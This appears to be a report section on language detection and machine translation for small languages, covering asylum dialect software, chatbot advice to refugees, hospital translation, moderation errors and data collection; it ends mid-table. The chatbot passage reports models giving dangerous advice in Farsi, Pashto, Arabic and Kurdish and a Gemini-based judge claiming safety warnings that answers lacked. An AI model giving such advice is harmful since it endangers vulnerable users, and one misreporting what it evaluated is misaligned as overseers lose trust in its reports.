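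Most of the published figures come from two replies by the German government to questions from members of parliament, *Einsatz von Dialekterkennungssoftware im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* of August 2022 and *Einsatz von IT-Assistenzsystemen und Künstlicher Intelligenz im Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* of November 2023. The government says it has no error rate, but it publishes a "recognition rate" from its own tests. The rate for Arabic dialects was about 80% from 2017 to 2020, 85% in 2022 and 87% in 2023. In 2022 it was 78% for Pashto and 73% for Dari and Farsi, which implies that the software failed to recognise more than one in four speakers of Dari or Farsi.

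The opposition members had asked for rates for each Arabic dialect, but the government gave only the overall rate. It did list the number of training recordings, which ranged from 6,680 for Levantine to 614 for Dari. The amount of training data does not fully explain the differences in accuracy, since Pashto had 5,404 recordings and still did badly. Some boundaries between languages or dialects may also be too blurred to detect. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software*, the linguist Mark Liberman calls drawing clear lines between spoken Iranian Persian, Dari and Pashto "pretty much hopeless".

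The 2022 reply also shows how often a report failed to support what applicants said about their origin, for first-time applicants without a passport. These are some of the percentages:

| Recorded nationality | 2021 | First half of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Algeria | 7.7 | 4.2 |
| Iraq | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Syria | 30.9 | 29.3 |
| Egypt | 33.3 | 40.6 |
| Sudan | 46.2 | 70.6 |
| Yemen | 8.7 | 72.2 |
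| All | 22.5 | 23.7 |

The software has no model for Sudanese or Yemeni Arabic, which may explain some of the high figures. But those figures may be based on very few people. The 2022 percentages for Yemen and Sudan exactly match 13 of 18 and 12 of 17, and the government left out only nationalities with fewer than ten cases. Syrians, who made up half of all the people tested, are a better guide. Some applicants may have falsely claimed to be Syrian. Others may have come from eastern Syria, where many people speak Arabic closer to Iraqi varieties.

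### How often a contradicting report is wrong

An official cannot tell from the recognition rate alone how likely it is that an applicant has lied when the report contradicts their account. That also depends on what share of applicants lie, just as the quality of a web collection in a language depends on how much of the web is in that language.

The published figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that, in line with the 85% recognition rate, reports support 85% of truthful applicants and contradict 85% of untruthful ones. If *u* is the share of untruthful applicants, the share of contradicting reports is

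0.15 × (1 − *u*) + 0.85 × *u*

In 2021 this share was 22.5%, which makes *u* about 10.7%. Out of 1,000 applicants, the reports would then divide as follows:

| | Report supports | Report contradicts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 759 | 134 | 893 |
| Untruthful | 16 | 91 | 107 |
| Total | 775 | 225 | 1,000 |

About 60% of the contradicting reports (134 of 225) would be about people who had told the truth. With the older recognition rate of 80%, the share would be 85%. With the 2023 figures, a recognition rate of 87% and 19% of reports failing to support the applicant, it would be 63%.

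The 60% estimate depends on assumptions that could make it too high or too low. A wrongly identified dialect may still fit the country an applicant named, which would mean fewer false alarms. The software also cannot detect a Lebanese person who claims to be Syrian, since both speak Levantine Arabic. Allowing for either would lower the estimate. But a laboratory test probably includes few people who grew up near a border, speak a minority dialect or have lived in several countries, and the software is likely to misjudge them more often.

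### The official defence

The German government says that the reports are one hint among many and do not count as proof. Officials use them to prepare specific questions for the asylum hearing, where applicants can explain a discrepancy. If serious doubts remain, BAMF can in exceptional cases order a separate language analysis, based on a new recording. If officials follow these rules, even a 60% share of false alarms might be acceptable, because a false alarm would lead to more questions, not a refusal.

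Verfassungsblog doubts that the reports have so little influence. An applicant's dialect is often the only information about their origin besides their own statements. BAMF could not explain exactly how its staff weigh a report in the final decision, and it does not specifically train them to avoid trusting automated results too much. Applicants can object at the hearing, but they cannot examine how the software reached its result. A university in Nuremberg evaluated DIAS in 2024, but BAMF had not published the results by June 2026. No court cases about the software were pending either, so there is little public evidence of whether a wrong report has ever changed a decision.

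Its use has nonetheless grown quickly, from 9,923 tests in 2020 to 22,947 in the first half of 2023 alone. Licences and other costs had reached about €4 million by August 2022. *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF* (Mrkaja, 2025) reports that in 2017 applicants challenged 73% of the agency's refusals in court and won 22% of those cases. Stephan Scheel, a sociologist who has studied the agency, says it hoped technology would repair its reputation.

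### Chatbots in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish

Refugees also ask chatbots for advice directly. In *Lost in AI mistranslation*, Respond Crisis Translation describes a test of this advice that it ran in 2025 with Taraaz, a research organisation that studies technology and human rights. Eight linguists made 655 evaluations of answers that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small gave in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish, comparing them with the models' English answers. The questions were about health care, asylum and legal procedures, school enrolment and digital surveillance.

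All three models gave less accurate and less useful answers in the four languages than in English. The gaps in accuracy and tone were widest for Sorani Kurdish and Pashto, and some of the Kurdish text was nonsense. The test rated the models' advice rather than their translations, so it does not measure how often they mistranslate. Advice can be dangerous even when the language is correct, as when one Farsi answer told a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy.

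Another question came from an undocumented person with chest pain, night sweats and weight loss who could not see a doctor. Every non-English answer listed herbal remedies. In English, Gemini sometimes refused to list them, warned that the symptoms were serious and recommended medical care. It never did this in Pashto, Arabic or Kurdish.

The researchers also had a Gemini-based program judge the same answers. The linguists found problems of tone and empathy in 241 cases and the program in 159. The linguists often answered "unsure" when asked whether an answer was fair, but the program never did. The program also sometimes credited a model with a safety warning that the model's answer did not contain.

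All three models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. There were only eight raters, and Respond Crisis Translation has an interest in the outcome because it provides human translators. Still, the results fit the pattern in translation tests.

### Translation in hospitals

An American study, *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019), tested the program on 100 sets of instructions that doctors had written for patients going home. Google Translate translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese. About 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones could have caused significant harm.

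In *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021) had native speakers judge translations of common phrases. The translations kept the overall meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian. One Armenian translation turned advice to take ibuprofen for pain into advice to take an "anti-tank missile".

The languages rank as one would expect from the amount of training text, but the percentages describe systems that are at least five years old. Neither study included languages such as K'iche' or Sorani Kurdish, so for many of the smallest languages the only evidence about medical translation is indirect and comes from general tests such as Meta's.

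Emerson (2026) argues in *Lost in translation*, a column in *The Irish Times*, that if AI translation can work in an emergency department, it can succeed in most places. That may be true for large languages, but success with them is weak evidence that the same software will work for a language for which it has hardly any training text.

### Rules on official use

In the United States the most specific rule covers health care. The Department of Health and Human Services issued it in May 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. If a hospital uses machine translation, a qualified human translator must review the result in any of three situations:

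- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care;
- accuracy is essential;
- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Discharge instructions would normally meet at least one of these conditions.

The broader federal policy on language services has weakened. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination based on national origin in federally funded programmes, has long been the basis for requiring language services. Executive Order 13166 of 2000 required federal agencies to give people with limited English meaningful access to their own services. Pacheco cites both as the basis of the Department of Homeland Security's language access plan, which the department has since archived.

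In March 2025 President Trump made English the country's official language and revoked the 2000 order. His order did not require agencies to stop offering language services. It also could not repeal Title VI, which is an act of Congress, and it did not cancel the 2024 health-care rule, because changing a regulation takes a separate procedure. In July 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its earlier guidance on language services and encouraged agencies to consider AI and machine translation as a cheaper way to communicate.

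A rule that requires human review also does little for people whom officials have wrongly recorded as Spanish speakers, because the hospital or agency would first have to find out that it needs, for example, a K'iche' translator.

In March 2023 OpenAI banned the use of ChatGPT for high-risk government decisions, including those on migration and asylum. The ban is hard to enforce when an individual official or applicant pastes in a document, and it does not help applicants who have already been refused.

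### Is an imperfect translation better than none?

The main argument for using machine translation despite its errors is that it is better than nothing. That argument holds only if no interpreter is available, the people using the tool can tell when it fails, and the stakes are low enough to tolerate errors.

Interpreters are in short supply. Tarjimly, a service that connects refugees with volunteer translators, received four times as many requests for Afghan languages in 2022 as in 2021. Speakers of Indigenous languages can wait in detention for months for an interpreter who knows their variety. Pacheco cites research in which 36% of Spanish speakers in detention received medical care, compared with 24% of Indigenous-language speakers, although factors other than language may have contributed to the difference.

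But whether an interpreter is available depends partly on how much officials will spend and how hard they look. The Pennsylvania trooper did not use the forms in his own vehicle, and Carlos eventually got a human translator. Koren, who used to work for Google Translate, says that contractors and aid organisations have strong incentives to cut costs. If they hire fewer interpreters because an app is cheap, they add to the shortage used to justify the app. Machine translation also tends to be worst for languages whose interpreters are hardest to find, such as Tzotzil, a Mayan language of Mexico for which Meta's results were poor.

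Users can notice some failures in conversation, because a strange reply prompts another question. The Pennsylvania trooper could see that a sentence about a bear made no sense. The Kansas question was harder to catch because the Spanish was so close to correct, but translating it back into English would have raised doubts, since the result was "Can I find the car?" Back-translation is less reliable for low-resource languages, because either translation could contain the error. Errors in written statements are harder to notice, because the official sees only fluent English and the applicant may be unable to read the form.

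Machine translation can be acceptable even when the stakes are high, depending mostly on whether someone can catch a mistake before it does irreversible harm. In an emergency, waiting an hour for an interpreter could be more dangerous than a rough translation of "Where does it hurt?", and staff can also point, repeat the question and examine the patient. In an asylum statement, one wrong word can lead to deportation, and there is usually time to have the translation checked.

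Human interpreters also make serious mistakes. Shehadeh, in a post for the Refugee Law Initiative at the University of London, describes an asylum seeker in Britain who gave the same account at two hearings with different interpreters. The account seemed coherent at one and inconsistent at the other, and the inconsistency was recorded as the applicant's fault. In another case an interpreter translated the Arabic word *bab* as "gate" instead of "door", which prolonged the proceedings.

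Shehadeh also reports that Britain does not require asylum interpreters to hold a qualification, and that one professional interpreter admitted leaving things out under time pressure. This evidence is thin, because Shehadeh is a school student who relied on four sources, none of which measured how often such errors occur. Becker also notes that interpreters who speak a different variety of an Indigenous language from the applicant make small mistakes that can damage the applicant's credibility.

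Machine translation should therefore be compared with the interpreter who would otherwise be available, who may be untrained or speak the wrong dialect. For a widely spoken language, a current chatbot could well produce a better written translation than that interpreter. But a human interpreter can ask what a word means, admit to not understanding and notice that someone is distressed or confused. Errors by either the interpreter or the program are hard to find if the file contains only English. A recording of the interview or a copy of the original statement lets a lawyer check the translation later.

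## Consequences on social media

Programs check far more social media posts than people could read, and a wrong language label can change what happens to a post without anyone noticing. In contrast, at least one official handles each asylum claim.

### What a platform does with the label

A platform can use a post's language label to choose which filters check the post, which moderator reviews it, and whether other users see a translation. Some filters are lists of banned words, and others are classifiers trained on posts that people have marked as acceptable or abusive. These filters depend on a word list or enough marked posts in the language, although companies also use multilingual models to apply patterns learned from English to smaller languages.

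Companies disclose little about these systems. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a non-profit in Washington, spent 18 months studying moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua, which together have about 270 million speakers. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the four languages.

Posts in these languages often don't reach a moderator who can read them. A policy lead at an American company told Bhatia and Elswah (2025, *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*) that a post from South Asia could go to a reviewer in Europe, the Middle East or Africa. The company does this so that reviewers apply the same rules everywhere. Some reviewers work from a machine translation into English and don't know what the original language was. If the English is odd, they can't tell whether the writer or the software is responsible,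 and they don't know which colleague to ask. One company representative said the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review.

### How one wrong label causes two opposite errors

In an invented example, a language detector mistakes the language of 10,000 posts for a larger one, and 100 of the posts are abusive. A filter built for the posts' actual language would catch 80% of the abuse and wrongly remove 1% of the harmless posts. The filter for the larger language catches 5% of the abuse and wrongly removes 2% of the harmless posts.

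| | Abusive posts removed | Harmless posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for the right language | 80 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 |
| Filter for the wrong language | 5 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 |
| No filter | 0 of 100 | 0 of 9,900 |

A filter built for a larger language misses most abuse in a smaller one because its training included none of the smaller language's insults. It also removes harmless posts because some ordinary words resemble insults in the larger language. Speakers therefore see more abuse and lose more of their own posts. Making the filter stricter or more lenient does not solve this, since either change reduces one error and increases the other.

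A Tamil journalist in India described the first error to Bhatia and Elswah. They reported death threats they had received in Tamil, and the platform replied that it had found no violation. When the journalist posted a screenshot of the abuse, the platform removed it. This is one person's account, and the removal suggests that the platform could detect abuse in the image, so an inability to process Tamil may not fully explain the error.

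In 2017, Facebook began removing Burmese posts that used *kalar*, a slur for Muslims and people of South Asian descent. The same syllables occur in ordinary words, including the Burmese for "chickpea", and users complained that harmless posts had disappeared too. Facebook acknowledged that it had trouble enforcing the rule, mainly because of context. It had the right language but matched the slur even inside other words. A filter for the wrong language would make this kind of mistake more often.

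Removals caused only by a wrong language label are hard to document because users rarely learn which language a filter was built for. Elswah and colleagues recommend that platforms disclose whether a person or a program made each decision, and whether the program was trained on the language of the post.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, commissioned the consultancy BSR to examine its moderation during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR reported in 2022 that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it may have sent some Arabic posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. Meta has since built a Hebrew classifier.

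### Myanmar and Ethiopia

The most serious consequences have come in countries where platforms grew quickly without enough staff who could read the posts. In Myanmar, Facebook had two Burmese-speaking moderators for more than 20 million users, according to ICT4Peace's *Social Media Democracy and Conflict in South Asia* (2025). Its recommendation systems promoted posts against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and these posts contributed to the 2017 violence that drove 700,000 people out of the country. A United Nations fact-finding mission in 2018 called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective". Facebook accepted that it had not done enough, and by November 2018 it had 99 reviewers who spoke Burmese.

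Burmese posts were technically difficult for Facebook to moderate. Many people in Myanmar typed with Zawgyi, a font that stores Burmese letters under different codes from Unicode, the international standard. The same word could therefore reach Facebook's filters in two forms. Facebook later built a detector to tell the two encodings apart and a converter to turn Zawgyi into Unicode.

Reuters reported, based on documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, that in 2020 Facebook also had no classifier for hate speech in Amharic or Oromo, two of Ethiopia's largest languages. Facebook replied that it had since added both and hired more people with knowledge of the country. In a case filed in Nairobi in 2022, Abrham Meareg blames Facebook for the killing of his father, an Ethiopian professor who had been named in posts on the platform. Meareg says he had reported the posts to Facebook.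 In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it could hear the case, despite Meta's objection.

More moderators would probably not have been enough in either country. The complaints also concern the software that recommends posts, which can spread an inflammatory message before even a fluent moderator sees it.

In Sri Lanka, the shortage may have been partly a choice. In 2020, Meta apologised for its role in the 2018 anti-Muslim riots there and promised to hire more staff who spoke Sinhala and Tamil. A former policy employee told Bhatia and Elswah that after the Easter Sunday attacks of 2019, the employee's company had used what seemed to be a hate-speech classifier for local languages. The company kept this quiet, and the employee was unsure whether it had previously lacked such tools or been unwilling to use them.

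### What the four CDT studies found

The CDT researchers surveyed 562 frequent social media users between April 2024 and March 2025. They also interviewed moderators, company staff, creators and activists, and held discussions with language-technology experts.

| | People surveyed | Had a post removed or restricted | Worried about hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 147 | 58% | 82% |
| Quechua | 161 | 42% | 77% |
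| Maghrebi Arabic | 111 | 41% | 77% |
| Kiswahili | 143 | 22% | 76% |

These figures are consistent with two opposite errors, but they do not measure error rates. The removals are self-reported, and some may have been justified. The Quechua survey used a convenience sample in which 85% of respondents had a university degree, and some respondents posted only in Spanish. Of the 83 Tamil speakers who had lost posts, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence their opinions and only one thought it did not understand their language.

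The interviews give stronger evidence about how the errors arise. Moderators for all four languages had to review dialects other than their own. In *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media*, Elswah (2024) found that outsourcing companies in Nairobi hired only Kenyans to review posts from across East Africa. *Shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan moderator may misread a Tanzanian's greeting even when the language is correctly identified.

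Moderators described targets of 700 to 1,000 posts a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 29 to 41 seconds for each post, too little time to look up an unfamiliar expression. Training usually lasts two weeks and relies mostly on Western examples.

Quechua moderators also had to work with rules translated from English into Spanish and then into Quechua. In *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur, 2026), a former moderator explains that hatred in Indigenous languages is usually expressed through a phrase or concept, but the company looked for single words. If a term had no Spanish equivalent, moderators had to write a report explaining why it broke the rules.

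Thakur also collected 28,625 comments on the accounts of six Quechua women with large followings on TikTok and YouTube. A classifier trained on English and Spanish marked 15.3% of the comments as some form of gender-based abuse. But 30.5% of the comments were mainly in Quechua, which the classifier probably handled badly. When Thakur counted only high-confidence results in Spanish and English, the share fell to 5.9%. The amount of abuse in Quechua remains unknown, because the classifier had the same weakness in Quechua as the platforms' filters. The evidence that abuse in Quechua stays up while similar Spanish comments disappear comes from interviews, and the collected comments cannot confirm it because they exclude anything the platforms had already removed.

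Companies told the CDT researchers that uniform worldwide rules let them handle huge numbers of posts, treat users equally and resist pressure from governments. They also said that tools for low-resource languages were expensive and lacked training data. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), who interviewed 22 AI experts working on detecting harmful content in the four languages, also blame a lack of investment and the companies' monopoly on user data, which keeps outside researchers from building better tools.

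JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, has moderators from each Kiswahili-speaking country review posts from their own country. It has only three million users, so its method may not work for a company with billions. A large platform could still assign posts this way where it already has staff, for example by sending Tanzanian posts to its Tanzanian moderators.

Larger platforms are automating more. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that Meta was extending its use of automation in November 2026, although it had blamed errors in its systems for restrictions on a Brazilian presidential campaign, an American protest coalition and a Senate candidate in Florida. Language did not cause those errors, but well-known organisations can get a company's attention far more easily than a Quechua speaker whose post disappears.

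### When the translation is the problem

Four well-known incidents involved translations that Facebook or Instagram showed to users.

In October 2017 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer in a West Bank settlement. He had captioned it "good morning" in Arabic, which Facebook translated as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. No Arabic-speaking officer read the caption before the arrest. Police released the man after a few hours, and Facebook apologised.

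In August 2018 Reuters reported on a Burmese post that urged people to kill every *kalar* they saw in Myanmar. Facebook had translated it into English as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar". Facebook then switched off translation from Burmese. The feature later returned, and in January 2020 it translated the name of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, as "Mr Shithole" in Burmese posts about his state visit. The company said its system had no Burmese examples of the name and had guessed.

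In July 2025 Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted in Kannada that he had paid his respects to the late actress B. Saroja Devi (Orie, *Meta apologizes after auto-translation mistakenly announces Indian state chief minister’s death*). Meta's automatic English translation began "Chief Minister Siddaramaiah passed away yesterday" and ended with him paying his last respects to her (NewsX, *Meta Apologises to Karnataka CM Over Translation Glitch Declaring Him ‘Dead’*, 2025). His media adviser wrote to Meta, which apologised and said it had fixed the fault. Siddaramaiah warned that such errors were especially dangerous in official communication (The Week, *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue*, 2025).

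The table compares these incidents with the Louisiana Creole posts that, as Dent and colleagues reported, platforms mistake for French.

| | Detection | Translation | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic greeting, 2017 | Apparently worked | Failed | Police did not ask an Arabic speaker |
| Burmese call to kill, 2018 | Probably worked | Failed | None before display |
| Xi Jinping's name, 2020 | Apparently worked | Failed | None before display |
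| Kannada condolence, 2025 | Apparently worked | Failed | None before display |
| Louisiana Creole posts | Failed | Failed as a result | Users cannot correct the label |

In all four famous cases the main fault was in translation. Only the Arabic case led to an arrest, because police treated the output as evidence. These cases are unlikely to be representative. Kannada has tens of millions of speakers and a chief minister whose complaint made international news, while a similar error in Louisiana Creole, which has far fewer speakers and no comparable official, would probably get less attention.

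The risk grows when platforms translate posts automatically. In December 2026 Meta's social network Threads, where users could already tap a button to translate a post, began testing this in the United States by showing Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts in English from the start (Hutchinson (2026), in *Threads tests automatic post translations*). Some worry that inaccurate translations will confuse conversations if readers cannot see the original. Chinese, Japanese and Korean are large languages that current systems translate fairly well. If Threads extends the feature to smaller languages, many more readers will see wrong translations, and fewer may realise that they are reading a translation.

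### African American English

Detection errors also affect varieties of the largest languages. In 2016 Su Lin Blodgett, Lisa Green and Brendan O'Connor tested the detector langid.py on American tweets. They combined the tweets' locations with census data to find the wording most associated with African American neighbourhoods and with white ones. The detector labelled 13.2% of the tweets closest to African American usage as not English, compared with 7.6% of those closest to white usage. In 2017 Blodgett and O'Connor tested both langid.py and commercial detectors and again found gaps, which tended to be largest for short tweets.

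These results show that a language with abundant text can still be poorly covered if the training examples come mainly from some of its speakers. The 2016 study also found that the gap disappeared when the researchers combined langid.py with their own model of the two groups' usage. The results are about a decade old and do not show how today's detectors perform.

Posts correctly detected as English can still be treated unfairly. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. Speakers may therefore have their posts wrongly rejected as non-English or wrongly flagged as offensive.

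### How speakers respond

Many users change their spelling to get past filters. Tamil speakers add asterisks or spaces, reverse letters or write in Latin script, though many use Latin script because their devices lack a convenient Tamil keyboard. Some Arabic speakers leave out the dots that distinguish letters such as *b*, *t* and *n*. Readers can usually work out the word from the context, but a program trained on normal spelling often cannot. Abusers can use the same tricks. A Tamil language advocate described people replacing the everyday word for "dog" with the classical one, or scrambling its letters, to get past the software while still being understood by readers.

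Other users look for help outside the normal reporting system. A Tanzanian creator repeatedly reported a Facebook account that impersonated a relative, without success. After a month she emailed someone she knew at Meta, and the account was gone in less than two hours. Groups of users also report a post or account together until the platform removes it, but people can use the same tactic to silence opponents.

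Some people leave platforms that remove their posts. A Tamil academic in Britain stopped using one after it kept removing 1980s newspaper clippings about the Tamil Tigers, the separatist group that fought in Sri Lanka's civil war. The group is on several terrorism lists, so the platform may have been applying its rules as written, but the academic was sharing the clippings as history.

Some Quechua speakers write in Quechua when they expect a platform to remove the same message in Spanish, because moderators cannot read Quechua. Using a language that moderators cannot read can also protect people from the authorities. The head of policy at an Indian social media company told Bhatia and Elswah that the company gives users' details to the police when a post has started a riot. The Palestinian worker's arrest shows that even a bad translation can expose someone to officials who could not otherwise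 have read the post.

The case for staying unreadable to platforms is weaker for people who are attacked in their own language. One Quechua creator told Thakur that she filters out sexualised comments herself by listing words to block. Speakers also have little control over how long their posts stay unreadable, since a company can start machine-translating them for review without telling them. They could then lose their privacy and still have moderators misread what they write.

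## Collecting data, and who controls it

When detection or translation fails for a small language, researchers and companies usually propose collecting more data. This works only if people can collect the data, the data is good, models improve when trained on it, and speakers benefit from the improvement. Projects since 2020 have tested all four conditions, with mixed results.

### Paying for translations

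Google and Meta have both paid professionals to translate texts into small languages. *SMOL* (Caswell, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's collections. Alastruey and colleagues used Meta's collection, MeDLEy, to train Omnilingual MT.

| | Text per language | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| GATITOS (Google) | about 4,000 words and short phrases | about 170 |
| SMOLSENT (Google) | 863 sentences | 81 |
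| SMOLDOC (Google) | 66 to 584 short documents | 100 |
| MeDLEy (Meta) | 605 paragraphs, about 2,200 sentences | 109 |

Neither paper gives the cost, though Meta reports that translators received market rates. In their African-language project, Li and colleagues paid $700 for 1,500 sentences. At that rate, MeDLEy would cost about $1,000 per language, or roughly $110,000 in total. The true figure is probably higher, because Meta wanted translators with near-native command of the source language and had the translations checked.

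With so little text, the choice of sentences matters. For SMOLSENT, Google started with a list of common English words. A program repeatedly picked the sentence with the largest share of its own words on the list, then crossed those words off. In a trial on nine languages, a model trained on sentences chosen this way scored 31.7 on chrF, against 30.5 for random sentences. But when the program searched the whole web, it tended to pick nonsense such as "Sell hand mood situation connect proper decision today spread true." A researcher therefore chose each sentence from batches of 20 and edited it. The final 863 sentences cover about 5,500 different words. Covering the same share of the list with random sentences would take 67 times as many.

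Meta's linguists concentrated on grammar. For example, English uses "we" whether or not the listener is included, while Indonesian uses *kita* to include the listener and *kami* to exclude them. The linguists listed 61 grammatical features, wrote paragraphs that used them, and added notes on who was speaking to whom.

They also tried to get around the shortage of translators who work from English. They wrote the paragraphs in five languages and had them translated into eight widely spoken ones, and each translator chose which of the eight to work from. One Spanish paragraph was translated into English, then Swahili, then Hehe, a language of Tanzania. In a similar project, Meta found it easier to recruit translators who worked from French, Indonesian, Swahili or Spanish than from German or Hindi.

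### Volunteers and research communities

Other projects start with people who already care about a language. Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, is a network of researchers who work on African languages. In 2020 it published translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and some contributors had no formal training in the field. Caswell and colleagues consider datasets from such groups especially good because their makers are usually fluent. Some groups also run their own translation services, such as GhanaNLP's Khaya for West African languages.

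AmericasNLP, a series of workshops on Indigenous languages of the Americas, runs contests in which every team receives the same data. *Improving Neural Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages with Multilingual Transfer Learning* (2022) lists the training data for the ten languages in the 2021 contest, from 3,883 sentence pairs for Asháninka, a language of Peru, to more than 100,000 for Quechua. According to Dhawan and colleagues, the University of Sheffield submitted a leading entry in 2023 that combined NLLB-200 with parallel text from many sources and a large amount of back-translated text.

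In 2025 the organisers entered a version of NLLB-200 that they had trained further. Only one team beat it, in one language, by 0.82 points on chrF++ (Carraro, Zevallos and colleagues, *The Constitution Speaks Nheengatu*, 2026). New methods alone therefore seem to add little.

Volunteers labelled documents for *CommonLID*, the set of web pages for testing detectors. Its organisers worked with regional research groups and held online labelling events. They offered authorship of the paper to anyone who labelled 100 documents, and used a leaderboard to encourage people to label more. Most contributors labelled 100 to 200 documents, and ten labelled more than 1,000.

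The organisers planned to sample up to 10,000 documents per language, but for some languages existing detectors found so few that volunteers had almost nothing to label. The organisers then offered authorship to anyone who labelled everything available. Many languages also had only one volunteer, so nobody could check that person's work.

An open invitation is not enough to attract volunteers either. Anyone can translate Meta's BOUQuET test through a public website, but by March 2026 volunteers had completed only two of its 275 languages that way. Mozilla's Common Voice community contributed another 16.

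### Recording speech

Common Voice has collected speech since 2017. Volunteers read sentences aloud on its website, and other volunteers listen and vote on whether each recording matches the text. It covers well over 100 languages. The method needs written sentences and people who can read them, so it is harder to use for mainly spoken languages. Reading aloud also sounds different from conversation.

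African Next Voices avoided that problem by recording everyday speech about subjects such as farming and health. It gathered about 9,000 hours in 18 languages of Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, with a $2.2 million grant from the Gates Foundation. If the grant covered everything, the project cost about $240 per hour of speech, or $120,000 per language.

*WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's African speech collection, which contains about 1,250 hours of transcribed natural speech. Google worked with partners in several African countries, and more than half of the paper's 47 authors work outside the company. Within four months, *WaxalNet* (2026) had tested and adapted speech recognisers for spontaneous speech in 19 African languages. Carnegie Mellon University Africa supplied researchers and native speakers for that work.

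### Is the new data good?

Professional translations also need checking. Google looked for duplicates, odd sentence lengths and suspicious similarity to the output of Google Translate, which its translators were not allowed to use. Some West African files used fonts that stored the wrong characters, and the Santali text had an unusual spelling in Latin letters. Google fixed these problems and then ran a language detector, which confused eight languages with close relatives and confirmed the rest.

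Google could not check whether the translations were fluent because it did not have trusted speakers outside the translation agency for every language. Translators of Mooré, a major language of Burkina Faso, also followed different spelling conventions, and Google plans to release a standardised version after consulting speakers.

Cleaning can remove good text as well as bad. *CommonLID* used langid.py to delete English lines that volunteers had labelled as other languages. The program mistook so many genuine lines in Irish, Scottish Gaelic, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona for English that *CommonLID* turned the filter off for those five languages.

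Artificial data needs stricter checks, but researchers do not always apply them. Alvarez and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate Comanche translations and compared them letter by letter with real ones. They set the minimum similarity at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which a mostly wrong sentence could reach. They described this as a starting point to raise later.

Spelling is hardest to settle where nobody has the authority to choose a standard. Nheengatu, an Amazonian language with 6,000 to 10,000 speakers, has been an official language of the Brazilian municipality of São Gabriel da Cachoeira since 2002. Carraro and colleagues collected about 13,000 Portuguese–Nheengatu sentence pairs as training data, including text from a 2023 translation of Brazil's constitution by fifteen Indigenous translators. The written sources follow at least four written traditions, and the transcribed speech adds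 another.

If words that differ only in their accents are counted as one, about 14% of the distinct Nheengatu words in the training data have more than one spelling, and these words make up 70% of the running text. For Portuguese the figures are 2% and 32%. Even the constitution spells "states" as *istadu-ita* 63 times and *istadu-itá* 23 times. Converting everything to one spelling did not improve the translation scores. Some readers will find any spelling a program produces unfamiliar, so the researchers think the community should choose.

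### What a known amount of data adds

Meta measured the effect of the paid collections on five African languages: Bambara, Mooré, Wolof, Yoruba and Luganda. It trained two existing models further on each collection and tested them on BOUQuET. The table shows average chrF++ scores.

| Added training data | Llama 3.1 from English | Llama 3.1 into English | NLLB-200 from English | NLLB-200 into English |
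|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 14.5 | 31.8 | 39.4 |
| SMOLSENT | 18.7 | 19.5 | 32.3 | 41.8 |
| MeDLEy | 22.3 | 23.2 | 30.6 | 43.4 |
| SMOLDOC | 25.1 | 23.1 | 32.9 | 41.2 |
| All three | 28.1 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 42.9 |

A few thousand sentences helped Llama far more than NLLB-200, which had already been trained on these languages. But even with all three collections, Llama scored lower than NLLB-200 did without any of them. Small, good collections are a cheap way to start on a language, but they do not replace a large amount of parallel text. Training on MeDLEy alone made NLLB-200 slightly worse at translating from English.

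Google got a similar result with a stronger model. Training Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google's three collections raised its average chrF score from 35.6 to 39.4 when translating from English into 80 languages. Putting ten well-chosen example sentences in the prompt instead raised the score to 37.7. On the languages that Google Translate already supported, the retrained Gemini scored 42.1, just below Google Translate's 43.2.

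Training can also make a model worse if the data repeats the same sentences too often. Google paid for translations of the same English sentences into 115 languages. When it trained Gemini to translate in both directions, each English sentence was the correct output about 115 times per pass through the data. Gemini fitted those sentences too closely and became worse at every task, so Google trained it to translate only from English.

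Meta had the same problem, and compared two ways of using the data in 25 languages with between 11,000 and 300,000 examples each. It trained one version of Omnilingual MT further on these examples. For another version, it searched the examples for sentences similar to the text being translated and put those in the prompt.

| chrF++ | 20 hardest, from English | 20 hardest, into English | 5 others, from English | 5 others, into English |
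|---|---|---|---|---|
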